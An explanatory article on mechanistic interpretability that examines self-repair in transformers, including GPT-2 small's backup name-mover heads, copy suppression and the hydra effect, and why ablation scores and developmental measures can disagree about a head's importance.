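# Self-repair and redundant attention heads: why ablation and developmental measures can disagree

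## Attention heads, ablation and the two kinds of measurement

An attention head is one of the parallel units in each layer of a transformer, the type of neural network used in most current language models. It copies information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to a later position and transforms it on the way. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that many interpretability researchers use as a test case, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers.

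Researchers have two broad ways to find out what an attention head does. In ablation, they remove the head while the model runs and look at the output. With developmental measures, they leave the head in place, make small changes to its weights or to the data, and measure how the model's error responds, often at many points during training. The two approaches sometimes disagree about the same head. One suspected reason is self-repair, in which later parts of the model change their behaviour after an ablation and make up for some of the damage, so an important head can look unimportant.

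### The residual stream

A transformer turns each input token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through the layers, each of which usually has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Each head and MLP computes a result from the vector and adds it back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. The paper also shows that the heads in a layer act independently. The usual formula joins the heads' results together and multiplies them by one large matrix, but this is the same as multiplying each result by its own slice of the matrix and summing. This is why it makes sense to speak of a single head's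 contribution.

After the last layer the model rescales the total and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, with the embedding $e$ written out,

$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(e + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a^l + m^l)\Big)\, G\, W_U$$

Here $a^l$ is the summed output of the heads in layer $l$, $m^l$ is the output of that layer's MLP, $\sigma$ is the size of the final total, $G$ is a learned scaling and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. When $\sigma$ is fixed, each logit is a sum with one term per component.

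The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model that performs well gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John". Researchers often measure performance by the difference between these two logits instead of the loss.

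Every later head and MLP takes the running total as its input, so an early head's output can change what all of them compute. Removing the early head removes its own contribution to the logit and may also change the contributions of the later heads and MLPs.

### What to put in a head's place

Researchers ablate a head by replacing its output $A(x)$ on input $x$ with another value. The three common choices are 0 (zero ablation), the average of $A$ over a dataset (mean ablation), and $A(x')$, the head's output on another input $x'$ drawn at random (resample ablation). None of these values depends on $x$, so all three methods remove whatever information the head's output carried about $x$.

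In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) objected to setting a head's output to zero because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset. They found zero ablation noisy and instead replaced the output with its mean. This removes information that varies between prompts, such as which name the head outputs, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it outputs a name at all. They took the mean over sentences with three unrelated names because a mean over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the model needs to solve the task.

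Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguished two ways a replacement value can do harm. It deletes information, which is the effect researchers want to measure, and it can also "spoof" information by inserting a signal that belongs to a different input or clashes with the rest of the network's activity. To estimate how much spoofing matters, they found the constant replacement value that damages the output least and compared its damage with that of the standard methods, using name-completion prompts like the one above. For the median component of GPT-2 small, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. The extra damage from the standard methods cannot come from deletion, because the best constant deletes just as much information. Ablation scores can therefore overstate a component's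 importance as well as understate it.

A newer criticism is that different ablation methods remove different amounts of signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses pairs of true and false statements and puts every intervention on one scale, where +1 is the intact signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal of the opposite statement. Zero and mean ablation fell at different points on this scale for different prompts. Two ablation scores for one head may therefore differ only because the two methods removed different amounts of signal.

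### The pruning studies of 2019

Doubts about what a low ablation score means go back to two studies of machine translation. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed the heads of an English–French model one at a time. In the encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence, removing a head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only eight of the 96 self-attention heads, and in four of those cases quality improved. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads cumulatively before performance dropped sharply, and 40% of the heads in a BERT language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU,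 a 100-point score of overlap with reference translations. The heads with a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's subject, were pruned last.

The two results are not quite comparable, because Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder as they pruned, so the remaining heads could take over work from the removed ones, whereas Michel and colleagues left the weights alone. Michel and colleagues also called most heads redundant "given the rest of the model". That qualification matters, since a head may be dispensable because it does nothing or because something else can do the same thing. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) give the example of two components that implement the same function. Removing either one has a small effect, which suggests that it is unimportant, but removing both has a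 large effect.

Michel and colleagues reported two findings that have held up well. First, they compared two ways of ordering heads for pruning: by the damage from removing each head singly, and by the derivative of the loss with respect to a factor that scales each head's output. The derivative, which reflects only a very small change, gave the better order. Second, they repeated the pruning at successive stages of training in a smaller German–English model and found that redundancy developed during training. In the first two passes through the data, quality fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, as if all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, the model kept 85 to 90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

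### Direct and total effect

To say precisely what a removal measures, McGrath and colleagues borrowed two quantities from the theory of causal inference. Let $Y(x)$ be the logit of the correct token on prompt $x$, let $h$ be the output of a head and $\tilde h$ its replacement, and let $M$ stand for all the components that come after the head. The notation "do" means that the researcher sets a value by hand. The total effect is

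$$\text{TE} = Y(x \mid \text{do}(h = \tilde h)) - Y(x)$$

and the direct effect is

$$\text{DE} = Y(x \mid \text{do}(h = \tilde h,\ M = M(x))) - Y(x)$$

The extra condition $M = M(x)$ holds the later components at the values they had in the intact model. Ordinary ablation omits this condition, so it measures the total effect.

Suppose an early head A adds 3 to the correct token's logit, a later head B adds 1, and a late MLP, C, subtracts 1, so the logit is 3. We then ablate A by setting its output to zero.

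| | A | B | C | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 | |
| A zeroed, B and C held fixed | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −3 (direct effect) |
| A zeroed, B and C free to react | 0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 (total effect) |

In the last row, B reads less of the right answer from the residual stream and adds 1.5 more than before, while C subtracts 0.5 less. Together they restore 2 of the 3 lost points. The ablation score alone would put A's importance at 1, the same as B's contribution in the intact model, although A contributed three times as much. With $\sigma$ fixed, the total effect always equals the direct effect plus the changes in what the later components add.

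McGrath and colleagues found that a part's total effect was smaller than its direct effect for most prompts and layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. The natural guess had been the opposite, since ablating a part should remove its own contribution and also disrupt whatever depends on it. They named the case in which later attention layers make up for the loss the hydra effect.

However, a small total effect does not prove that repair has taken place. In one of their toy models, a later component always subtracts exactly what an earlier one adds, which they called erasure. The output is zero whether or not the earlier component is present, so ablating it changes nothing, but there was no net contribution for repair to restore. In the table, C behaves like a partial eraser and B like a repairing head, and the ablation score alone does not separate their effects.

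### Backups and duplicates

Heads can stand in for one another in two different ways. A backup head contributes little in the intact model and takes over when the head that normally does the job is gone. Duplicate heads do the same job at the same time. (The "duplicate token heads" that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small are something else: they detect that a word has occurred before.)

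The standard example of a backup comes from the same work. Three heads in GPT-2 small, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero), copy the correct name to the output in prompts like the one about Mary and John. When the researchers ablate these three, several other heads copy the name instead. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares such cases to a puzzle that philosophers of causation call preemption. For example, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's arrives, but his would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown hers. Duplicates correspond to overdetermination, where both rocks strike at once and either would have been enough to shatter the bottle.

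Mueller held that in a case of preemption, single ablations find the primary head and miss only the backup. This seems to overstate what ablation can find. If the backup were perfect, removing the primary head would not change the output, just as the bottle still breaks without Suzy. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, concluded that standard scores can underestimate the primary head because other heads cover its loss, and the backup because it has not yet acted. They also proved that a perfectly idle backup can match a useless head in its activation, in the output's sensitivity to it and in its single-ablation effect, so no score built from those quantities in the intact model can distinguish them.

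It is less certain how idle real backup heads are. When Ahmad and colleagues gradually reduced the name-copying circuit's signal, seven of the ten heads they could test responded roughly linearly, and all seven had already opposed the signal before it was reduced. On this account, the heads' opposition weakens as the signal does, and nothing switches on. An ordinary ablation gives only one point on the line and cannot distinguish a gradual response from a switch, so "silent until needed" is best treated as the limiting case.

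Duplicates pose a different problem, since each has a full direct effect in the intact model. As long as their contributions to the logit add up, ablating one lowers the logit by its share, which the researcher can see. Mueller noted in 2024 that components in large language models usually add up in this way, and that nobody had yet demonstrated strict overdetermination there. Their effects on the loss, however, do not add up. If two heads each raise the correct token's logit by 4 over a single rival, the loss is almost zero with both present. Removing one raises it by about 0.02, and removing both raises it by 0.69, the loss from guessing between the two tokens at random. Ablating either head alone therefore barely changes the loss, even though it lowers the logit by 4. A later component that saturates would hide duplicates in the same way.

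### Measuring a head in place

Developmental measures leave the head in place. A researcher either varies one head's weights slightly, with the rest of the network fixed, and records how much the loss rises, or shifts the training data slightly, for example towards computer code, and estimates how the head's contribution to the loss changes. The first method underlies the refined learning coefficient, which *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced to measure how tightly the loss constrains a head's weights. The second underlies susceptibility, from *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Repeating the weight measurement throughout training gives a curve for each head, and in a small two-layer model, heads that did similar things had curves of similar shape. Because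 the head stays in place, later components still receive nearly their usual input, so a backup that activates only after a large disruption should stay inactive. This protection is weaker if compensation is proportional, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, because even a slight change would then trigger a slight correction.

Such a measure does not test whether the model can do without the head. It shows that the loss depends on the head's weights in a characteristic way, which can be true even if another head could do the same work or already does it. Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between their token-by-token values and the change in loss after ablation, and took this as a sign that susceptibility carries information of its own. It could also mean that one of the two measurements is a poor guide to what heads do. When a developmental measure marks a head as specialised but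 ablation finds little effect, ablation may have missed a working part that the rest of the model can cover for, or the developmental measure may have counted a head that does no work of its own.

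## Backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the first known case of self-repair among attention heads during a routine check. They wanted to explain how GPT-2 small finds the right name in prompts like the earlier one, in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink. They had traced the last step to the three name-copying heads. To make sure they had not missed others of the same kind, they removed all three together, and the model still chose the right name almost as clearly as before.

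### The task and its circuit

Researchers call this task indirect object identification. The model should predict the name that appears once, which is the indirect object, Mary, rather than the subject, John, who appears twice. On a nearly identical sentence in *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35. The difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" about 15 times as likely as "John" (70% against 4.5%). Taking the difference cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as evidence that a person's name should come next. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates and random names. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

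Their explanation is a circuit, a subset of the model's components that carry out a behaviour together. It contains 26 of the 144 heads and reaches the answer by elimination. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John". Four induction heads detect the same repetition using the output of two heads that attend to the previous token. Both groups pass on the position of the first "John". Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry this information to the last word of the prompt, where it reduces later heads' attention to "John". These later heads, the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), attend mostly to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59, and copy what they attend to.

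The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Reversing both signals changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Reversing only the position gave −0.99, and reversing only the name gave 1.77.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, so they found the name movers first. Their method, path patching, replaces one head's output with its output on a sentence that has three unrelated names. All other heads keep their normal outputs, so the change can reach the logits only directly or through MLPs. The result is close to the head's direct effect, but includes any response from later MLPs. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so these two heads, which the researchers called negative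 name movers, normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

They then tested whether the name movers copy names in general. They took the model's internal vector for a name, passed it through a head's output weights and checked which tokens scored highest. For each name mover, the input name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lowered the scores of the names they attended to. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) later sorted all five heads into the same two groups using only the model's weights. The evidence for what these heads do therefore doesn't rest on ablation.

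### Removing the name movers

Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, or about 0.18. Gong and colleagues later repeated the ablation on their own prompts and found a drop from 2.57 to 2.29, about 11%. Both drops are small given that these heads have the largest positive direct effects in the model.

Wang and colleagues ran path patching again on the ablated model to see which heads were compensating. Several heads that had made small positive contributions were now the main contributors. The negative heads' contributions also became less negative, and head 10.7's became positive. The researchers selected eight heads that had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another class, and named them backup name movers. They described the choice as arbitrary and said the exact selection made little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

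The eight do different things in the intact model:

| Backup heads | Behaviour before the name movers are removed |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | attend to "Mary" and copy it, much as name movers do |
| 10.2, 11.9 | attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both |
| 11.2 | attends more to the first "John" and mainly copies that |
| 9.7 | attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit |

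Only half of them, then, look like spare name movers. (Elsewhere in the paper the researchers describe the last head as copying the second "John", which would hurt the logit difference.)

Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot be backups in the strict sense, because removing 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 cannot change what they compute. Heads in the same layer do not read each other's output, and 10.0 is in a later layer. The measured effect of 9.0 and 9.7 on the logits could change only if later MLPs or the final rescaling processed the same output differently. They probably made the list because the researchers selected heads by their effect after the removal, not by how much it had grown. The other six, four in layer 10 and two in layer 11, could have reacted.

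A second experiment shows the takeover one head at a time. Wang and colleagues wanted to check that every head in the circuit was necessary, a criterion they called minimality. They isolated the circuit by ablating every head outside it, and then removed members in sequence:

| Head removed next | Class | Logit difference left |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 2.62 |
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.26 |
| 10.0 | name mover | 1.91 |
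| 9.6 | name mover | 2.11 |
| 10.10 | backup | 1.88 |
| 10.6 | backup | 1.65 |
| 10.2 | backup | 1.49 |
| 10.1 | backup | 1.37 |
| 11.2 | backup | 0.95 |
| 9.7 | backup | 0.81 |

The starting logit difference is lower than the 3.10 that the researchers reported for the same circuit elsewhere. Removing the third name mover, head 9.6, raised the logit difference by 0.20. The heads after it must have shifted by more than head 9.6 had been contributing, so its ablation score at that point had the wrong sign. Head 11.2 mainly copies the wrong name in the intact model, but once the other heads were gone, removing it lowered the logit difference by 0.42, more than removing head 9.9 had at the start. All these numbers depend on the order in which the heads were removed.

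It is unclear why a model would have such heads. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but McGrath and colleagues later found self-repair in models trained without it.

### The completeness test

The backups also exposed a weakness in the usual way of checking a circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference with every head outside $C$ ablated. The first check, faithfulness, measures how close $F(C)$ is to $F(M)$. The full circuit passed reasonably well, with a gap of 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. But a simpler circuit without backups or negative heads had a gap of only 0.1, so the backups seem unnecessary when judged by faithfulness alone.

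Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter criterion, completeness. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$\big|\,F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\,\big|$$

should be small. The circuit and the model should behave alike when both are intact, and they should still behave alike after losing the same heads.

A circuit without backups fails this test when $K$ is the set of name movers. Without these heads, the whole model keeps about 95% of its logit difference because the backups take over. The circuit has nothing to replace the heads that copy names, so its performance collapses. It may describe the intact model accurately, but it wrongly predicts what happens when part of the model is missing.

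Adding the eight backups closed that gap, but a circuit of 26 heads has over 67 million subsets, too many to check. The researchers tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the incompleteness scores were small. They then built subsets greedily, repeatedly drawing ten candidate heads at random and removing the one that changed the score most. This search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The researchers could not interpret these sets. The experiments left the MLPs in place, so the mismatch must come from heads outside the 26.

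The completeness criterion penalizes a circuit for omitting heads that do little until other heads are ablated. Wang and colleagues motivated it with a toy model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them. An explanation that includes only one circuit is incomplete because the model uses both. In the terms of the previous section, those circuits are duplicates. The argument is weaker for backups, which the intact model barely uses for this task. Leaving them out is defensible if the aim is to describe ordinary operation, but not if the aim is to predict what an ablation will do.

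### Copy suppression

The negative heads were puzzling at first because lowering the right answer's logit seems harmful. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained them. Suppose a model reads "All's fair in love and". Early layers tend to predict words that have already appeared, so they predict "love" again. Head 10.7 responds to that prediction by attending back to the earlier "love" and lowering its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The paper calls this copy suppression.

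They found the same mechanism in the head's weights. When 10.7 attends to a token, it should push down that token more than others, and for 84.7% of the vocabulary the token is among the ten whose logits fall most. The head should also attend to whichever token the model is currently predicting, and this held for 95.7% of the vocabulary. To see how much of the head's behaviour this explains on ordinary text, they stripped out everything the head does except copy suppression and computed

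$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression only}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

where each $D$ is the average distance (KL divergence) between the model's normal output probabilities and its probabilities after the change. The answer was 76.9%. It depends on the yardstick, and fell to 45% when they used the absolute change in loss.

In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary". The negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, then attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, but not enough to change the model's choice. Ablating the name movers removes the prediction, so the negative heads have less to suppress. To confirm this, McDougall and colleagues replaced only what the negative heads receive from the name movers. Both heads then attended about equally to the two names, with a remaining gap in attention of 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10.

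How much of the self-repair comes from this? Let $x_c$ be what a later component $c$ contributes to the logit difference in the intact model, and $y_c$ what it contributes after the ablation. Its share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

with the sum running over all components after the name movers. A head that goes from −2 to −1 counts as much as one that goes from 0 to +1, although the first never favours "Mary". By this measure, 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the repair. The other 61% is the net change in everything else, including the backup heads.

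It is not quite clear which ablation the 39% refers to. The conference version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes removing all three name movers, but the plot's caption mentions only those in layer 9, and the plot includes 10.0 among the later heads. If 10.0 was still in place, part of the repair came from a head that was already a name mover and increased its existing contribution.

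The backup heads react in the opposite way from the negative heads. McDougall and colleagues traced this to the weights too, with the matrix

$$T^\top\, W_{OV}^\top\, W_{QK}\, T$$

Here $T$ represents each token after the first MLP, $W_{OV}$ determines what a name mover writes, and $W_{QK}$ determines where a later head attends. The matrix shows how copying one name changes the later head's attention to every name. Across 141 names, the negative heads attended more to a name that a name mover had copied, and the backup heads attended less to it. While the name movers are working, their output reduces the backups' attention to "Mary", and without that output the backups attend to "Mary" and copy it.

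When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary" from what the backup heads read, most of the backup heads hardly changed. Whatever suppresses the backup heads must therefore lie mainly in the rest of the name movers' output, and the researchers could not say what that rest represents. Even for the negative heads, it mattered slightly more than the part that raises the logit of "Mary".

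A more recent experiment gives copy suppression a larger role. Ahmad and colleagues varied the name signal from heads 9.6 and 9.9 (see the previous section) and measured how strongly each later head's contribution changed in the opposite direction. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times that of 11.2, the next largest. It accounts for about two-thirds of the total across the ten heads they tested. This share is not directly comparable with the 39%, because they measured total effects, which overlap when one head influences another.

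The same slopes raise doubts about two of the backups, 10.1 and 10.6, which are among the heads that most resemble name movers. Of the six backups that could have reacted, four responded measurably but these two did not, possibly because 11.10 comes later and could cancel any increase in their direct contribution. The result also depends on the reference point, since both heads passed the test when the researchers used a different one. Head 10.0 also has a negative slope, but it raises the logit of "Mary" and adds less when the layer 9 heads add more, so a negative slope doesn't always mean that a head opposes the right answer.

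These findings should be checked before being applied to other models. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but the effect was weaker than in GPT-2 small, and the mechanism behind the name task did not carry over.

### How single-head ablation ranks these heads

Ranking heads by how far the logit difference falls when each is removed alone would place the name movers in layer 9 lower than their direct effects would, because every head in layers 10 and 11 can change its output in response to their removal. Head 10.0 would be less affected because only one layer of heads follows it. The name movers would still show up in the ranking. Removing 9.9 alone from the isolated circuit lowered the circuit's logit difference by 0.36, or 14%. The near-total repair appeared when all three name movers were removed together.

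Single ablations would be worst at detecting the backups, because the name movers still perform the task when a backup is removed. Gong and colleagues tested how well single ablations distinguish the eight documented backups from the other heads. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Removing the name movers first worked much better.

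Removing a negative head raises the logit difference, so a ranking by damage would put these heads at the very bottom, below heads that do nothing. A ranking by the absolute size of the effect would include them but still underrate 10.7. In the isolated circuit, removing 10.7 alone raised the logit difference by 0.65, while removing it with 11.10 already gone raised the difference by 0.94. The later head, 11.10, had masked about a third of 10.7's effect because it can still suppress a name that 10.7 fails to suppress. On ordinary text, removing 10.7 raises the model's loss, so the head is useful there and its apparent harm is specific to the name task.

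A low score for a backup head roughly reflects how much the head contributes to this task in the intact model, but it understates what the head can do. These heads also do other work. When Wang and colleagues gave the model a random sequence of tokens and then repeated it, most of the name movers and backups helped to predict the next token. They thought it unlikely that training would keep a perfectly redundant part, and more likely that heads look redundant when studied on a narrow slice of the training data. A developmental measure taken over ordinary text could therefore show 10.10 as specialised because of work unrelated to standing in for 9.9.

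## The hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found behaviour similar to that of GPT-2 small's backup heads in a model more than fifty times as large, which suggests that the effect is not peculiar to one small model and one kind of sentence. They had been trying to automate ablation studies with a program that repeatedly removes components and uses the damage to map the model's structure. Such a program can go wrong if the rest of the model compensates for each loss, so they measured how much of the damage this compensation offsets.

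### Prompts and replacement values

The model belongs to DeepMind's Chinchilla family of language models and has 7 billion parameters in 32 layers. The researchers removed whole attention layers (all the heads in a layer at once) and, in separate runs, whole MLP layers.

The prompts were factual statements with the end missing, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". They come from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng, Bau and colleagues built in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to test methods for overwriting single facts in a language model. (The hydra paper mistakenly credits it to Wang and colleagues.) McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts and described them as the full dataset, but *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives its size as 21,919 records. They probably used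 a smaller file from the same project, which has exactly 1,209 records and which Ahmad and colleagues also used. That file appears to contain facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, already completed correctly. If so, the prompts were fairly easy for the 7-billion-parameter model, which is more than four times as large.

The researchers used resample ablation, replacing a layer's output at the last token of the prompt with its outputs from 15 other prompts and averaging the effects. They preferred this to inserting zeros because a model trained without dropping layers has never processed a layer output of all zeros, whereas each replacement is a value the layer produces. Single replacements gave noisy results, but on average they brought the layer's own contribution to the logit close to zero.

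### Two scores for the same layer

McGrath and colleagues scored each layer's importance in two ways, both based on the logit of whichever token the model ranked first. For the unembedding score, they multiplied the layer's output directly by the unembedding matrix, with the final rescaling fixed at its value in the intact model. For attention layer $l$ and top-ranked token $i$,

$$\Delta_{\text{unembed},l} = \left[\frac{a^l}{\sigma}\, G\, W_U\right]_i$$

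This is the layer's own term in the sum that makes up the logit. The researchers also subtracted the average over all tokens in the vocabulary, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's output probabilities. Apart from its sign, the score is almost exactly the direct effect of removing the layer. The small difference is what the replacement output adds to the same token's logit.

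The ablation score, $\Delta_{\text{ablate},l}$, is the total effect of the replacement on the same logit. A layer that supports the top token has a positive unembedding score and a negative ablation score, so it only makes sense to compare their magnitudes.

Ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers after it, making the ablation score at least as large as the unembedding score, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. The two scores were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, which have few layers after them to respond to the ablation. Early layers fitted the expectation better. Ablating one had a large effect on the output even though it added almost nothing to the logit directly, because early layers mostly prepare inputs for other layers.

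### The compensatory effect

To find out why ablation did less damage than expected, the researchers recorded every layer's contribution to the logit, ablated one layer, and recorded the contributions again. Ablating a layer cannot affect the layers before it, so any change in the other layers' contributions must come from later ones.

The researchers first looked at individual prompts. In one, they ablated attention layer 18, which had been contributing strongly, and attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more. Layer 20 also responded in their other example. The remaining attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLPs had been lowering the top token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. The researchers named the attention layers' response after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They admitted in a footnote that the comparison is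 loose, because sometimes only one head grows and the model gets weaker on average, whereas the Hydra gets stronger with each cut.

They called this early evidence "largely anecdotal" and went on to ablate every layer on all 1,209 prompts. Let $D(c)$ be what component $c$ contributes to the logit in the intact model, and $D_k(c)$ what it contributes after the ablation of attention layer $k$. The compensatory effect is the sum of the changes in everything downstream:

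$$\text{CE}_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \big[D_k(a^l) - D(a^l)\big] + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \big[D_k(m^l) - D(m^l)\big]$$

The first sum covers later attention layers and the second covers MLPs. The second starts at $k$ because the MLP in that layer comes after the attention heads and can respond when they are ablated. Neither sum includes earlier layers, whose contributions can still grow or shrink when the final rescaling changes. Rushing and Nanda later found that this rescaling also accounts for some of the repair (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024).

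For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues plotted the compensatory effect against the layer's direct effect, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line. The two were closely related only at intermediate depths. There, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer had been adding 2 to the top token, for example, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 0.6. The slope of the line was below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation was incomplete on average. (Layers near the input add so little directly that a slope there means little.)

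The fit was best at layer 23, where the layer's contribution on each prompt explained 92% of the variance in the downstream response. That figure measures how close the prompts lay to the line, not how much of the damage was repaired. The slope gives the share repaired, and a line can fit closely whether its slope is 0.2 or 0.9.

Compensation can distort a ranking of layers because the last layers have almost nothing after them that could compensate. If compensation restored 70% everywhere, it would do little harm to the ranking, since every ablation score would shrink by the same factor. But if it restores 70% only for a middle layer that adds 3 to the logit, that layer gets an ablation score of 0.9, while a final layer that adds 1 keeps a score of 1 and ranks above it. McGrath and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that repair is usually partial, because an automated search still has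 some signal to work with. But such a search will tend to undervalue the middle of the network.

### Later layers that add more and later layers that erase less

The compensatory effect combines two kinds of change, and the paper illustrates them with toy equations. Let $u$ be the input, let an early component output $x$, which equals $u$ in the intact model, and let a later component output $f(x,u)$. The final output is

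$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

McGrath and colleagues asked which functions $f$ would leave $y$ unchanged when a researcher sets $x$ to zero, and gave two answers:

| | Later component $f(x,u)$ | $y$ in the intact model | $y$ with $x$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $-x$ | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 if $x = u$, otherwise $u$ | $u$ | $u$ |

Ablating the early component gives a score of zero in both rows, but the intact pair adds to the output only under self-repair. The erasing component only needs to read $x$, while the repairing component also needs its own access to $u$ to supply the answer.

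Erasure in real models is partial, which affects how to read the 70%. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$. This looks like 70% repair, but the pair was only adding $0.3x$. Here the ablation score fairly measures the early component's net contribution, and the unembedding score overstates it. The compensatory effect is the same if a later attention layer instead starts adding $0.7x$ after the ablation. In that case, the intact model was getting the full $x$ from the early component, and the ablation score misses most of it.

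McGrath and colleagues therefore also plotted the two sources separately. Changes in attention made up a considerably larger part of the response when they ablated earlier layers. By layer 22, the MLPs' response was more predictive than attention's, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs that erased less. So the paper's most striking number, 92%, describes a layer for which hardly any other attention layer compensates. The paper still attributes it to the hydra effect, which is misleading if the term refers to attention. Position may explain part of the shift, since layer 20, which compensated on both example prompts, comes before layers 22 and 23 and cannot respond when they are ablated.

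Layer 20 may be able to compensate for layer 18 because the researchers replaced layer 18's output only at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues found that when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, MLPs in its middle layers contribute heavily at the last token of the subject, which is "Wagner" in this example. Attention in later layers then carries the result to the end of the prompt. If the Chinchilla model works similarly, the ablation blocks only one transfer of the fact. The fact is still available at "Wagner", and a later attention layer can copy it from there. McGrath and colleagues didn't test this. They also left open whether layer 20 only makes up for the lost logit or also restores other information that layer 18 would have passed on.

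More recent work supports the erasure half of the account and suggests that erasure happens all the time. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text, with nothing ablated. In five of seven model families, a layer's output pointed partly in the opposite direction to that of the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites). When the researchers varied the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction varied with it, which shows that the later layer was reacting to the earlier one. In OLMo 7B, which has published training checkpoints, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and began to appear by 21%. This may not be the mechanism that McGrath and colleagues described, however.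 The corrections were strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, whereas the MLPs in the earlier study are late, and a layer can reverse part of its neighbour's output without changing the logit of the top token.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea more directly in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model whether a statement was true or false and found one or two neurons that carried just over half of its preference for the right verdict. They then weakened the signal from these neurons in steps. Of the 81 later components they could test, mostly single neurons or parts of a head's output, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those moved against the signal. A straight line fitted to the responses at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between. This looks like partial erasure, unlike the toy equation for self-repair,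 in which the later component switches on as soon as $x$ differs from $u$. The figure of 52 is weak evidence of how common such components are, because they only examined components whose weights promote or suppress words to do with truth. They also did not ablate whole attention layers, so layer 20's response could still be a takeover of the kind in the toy equation.

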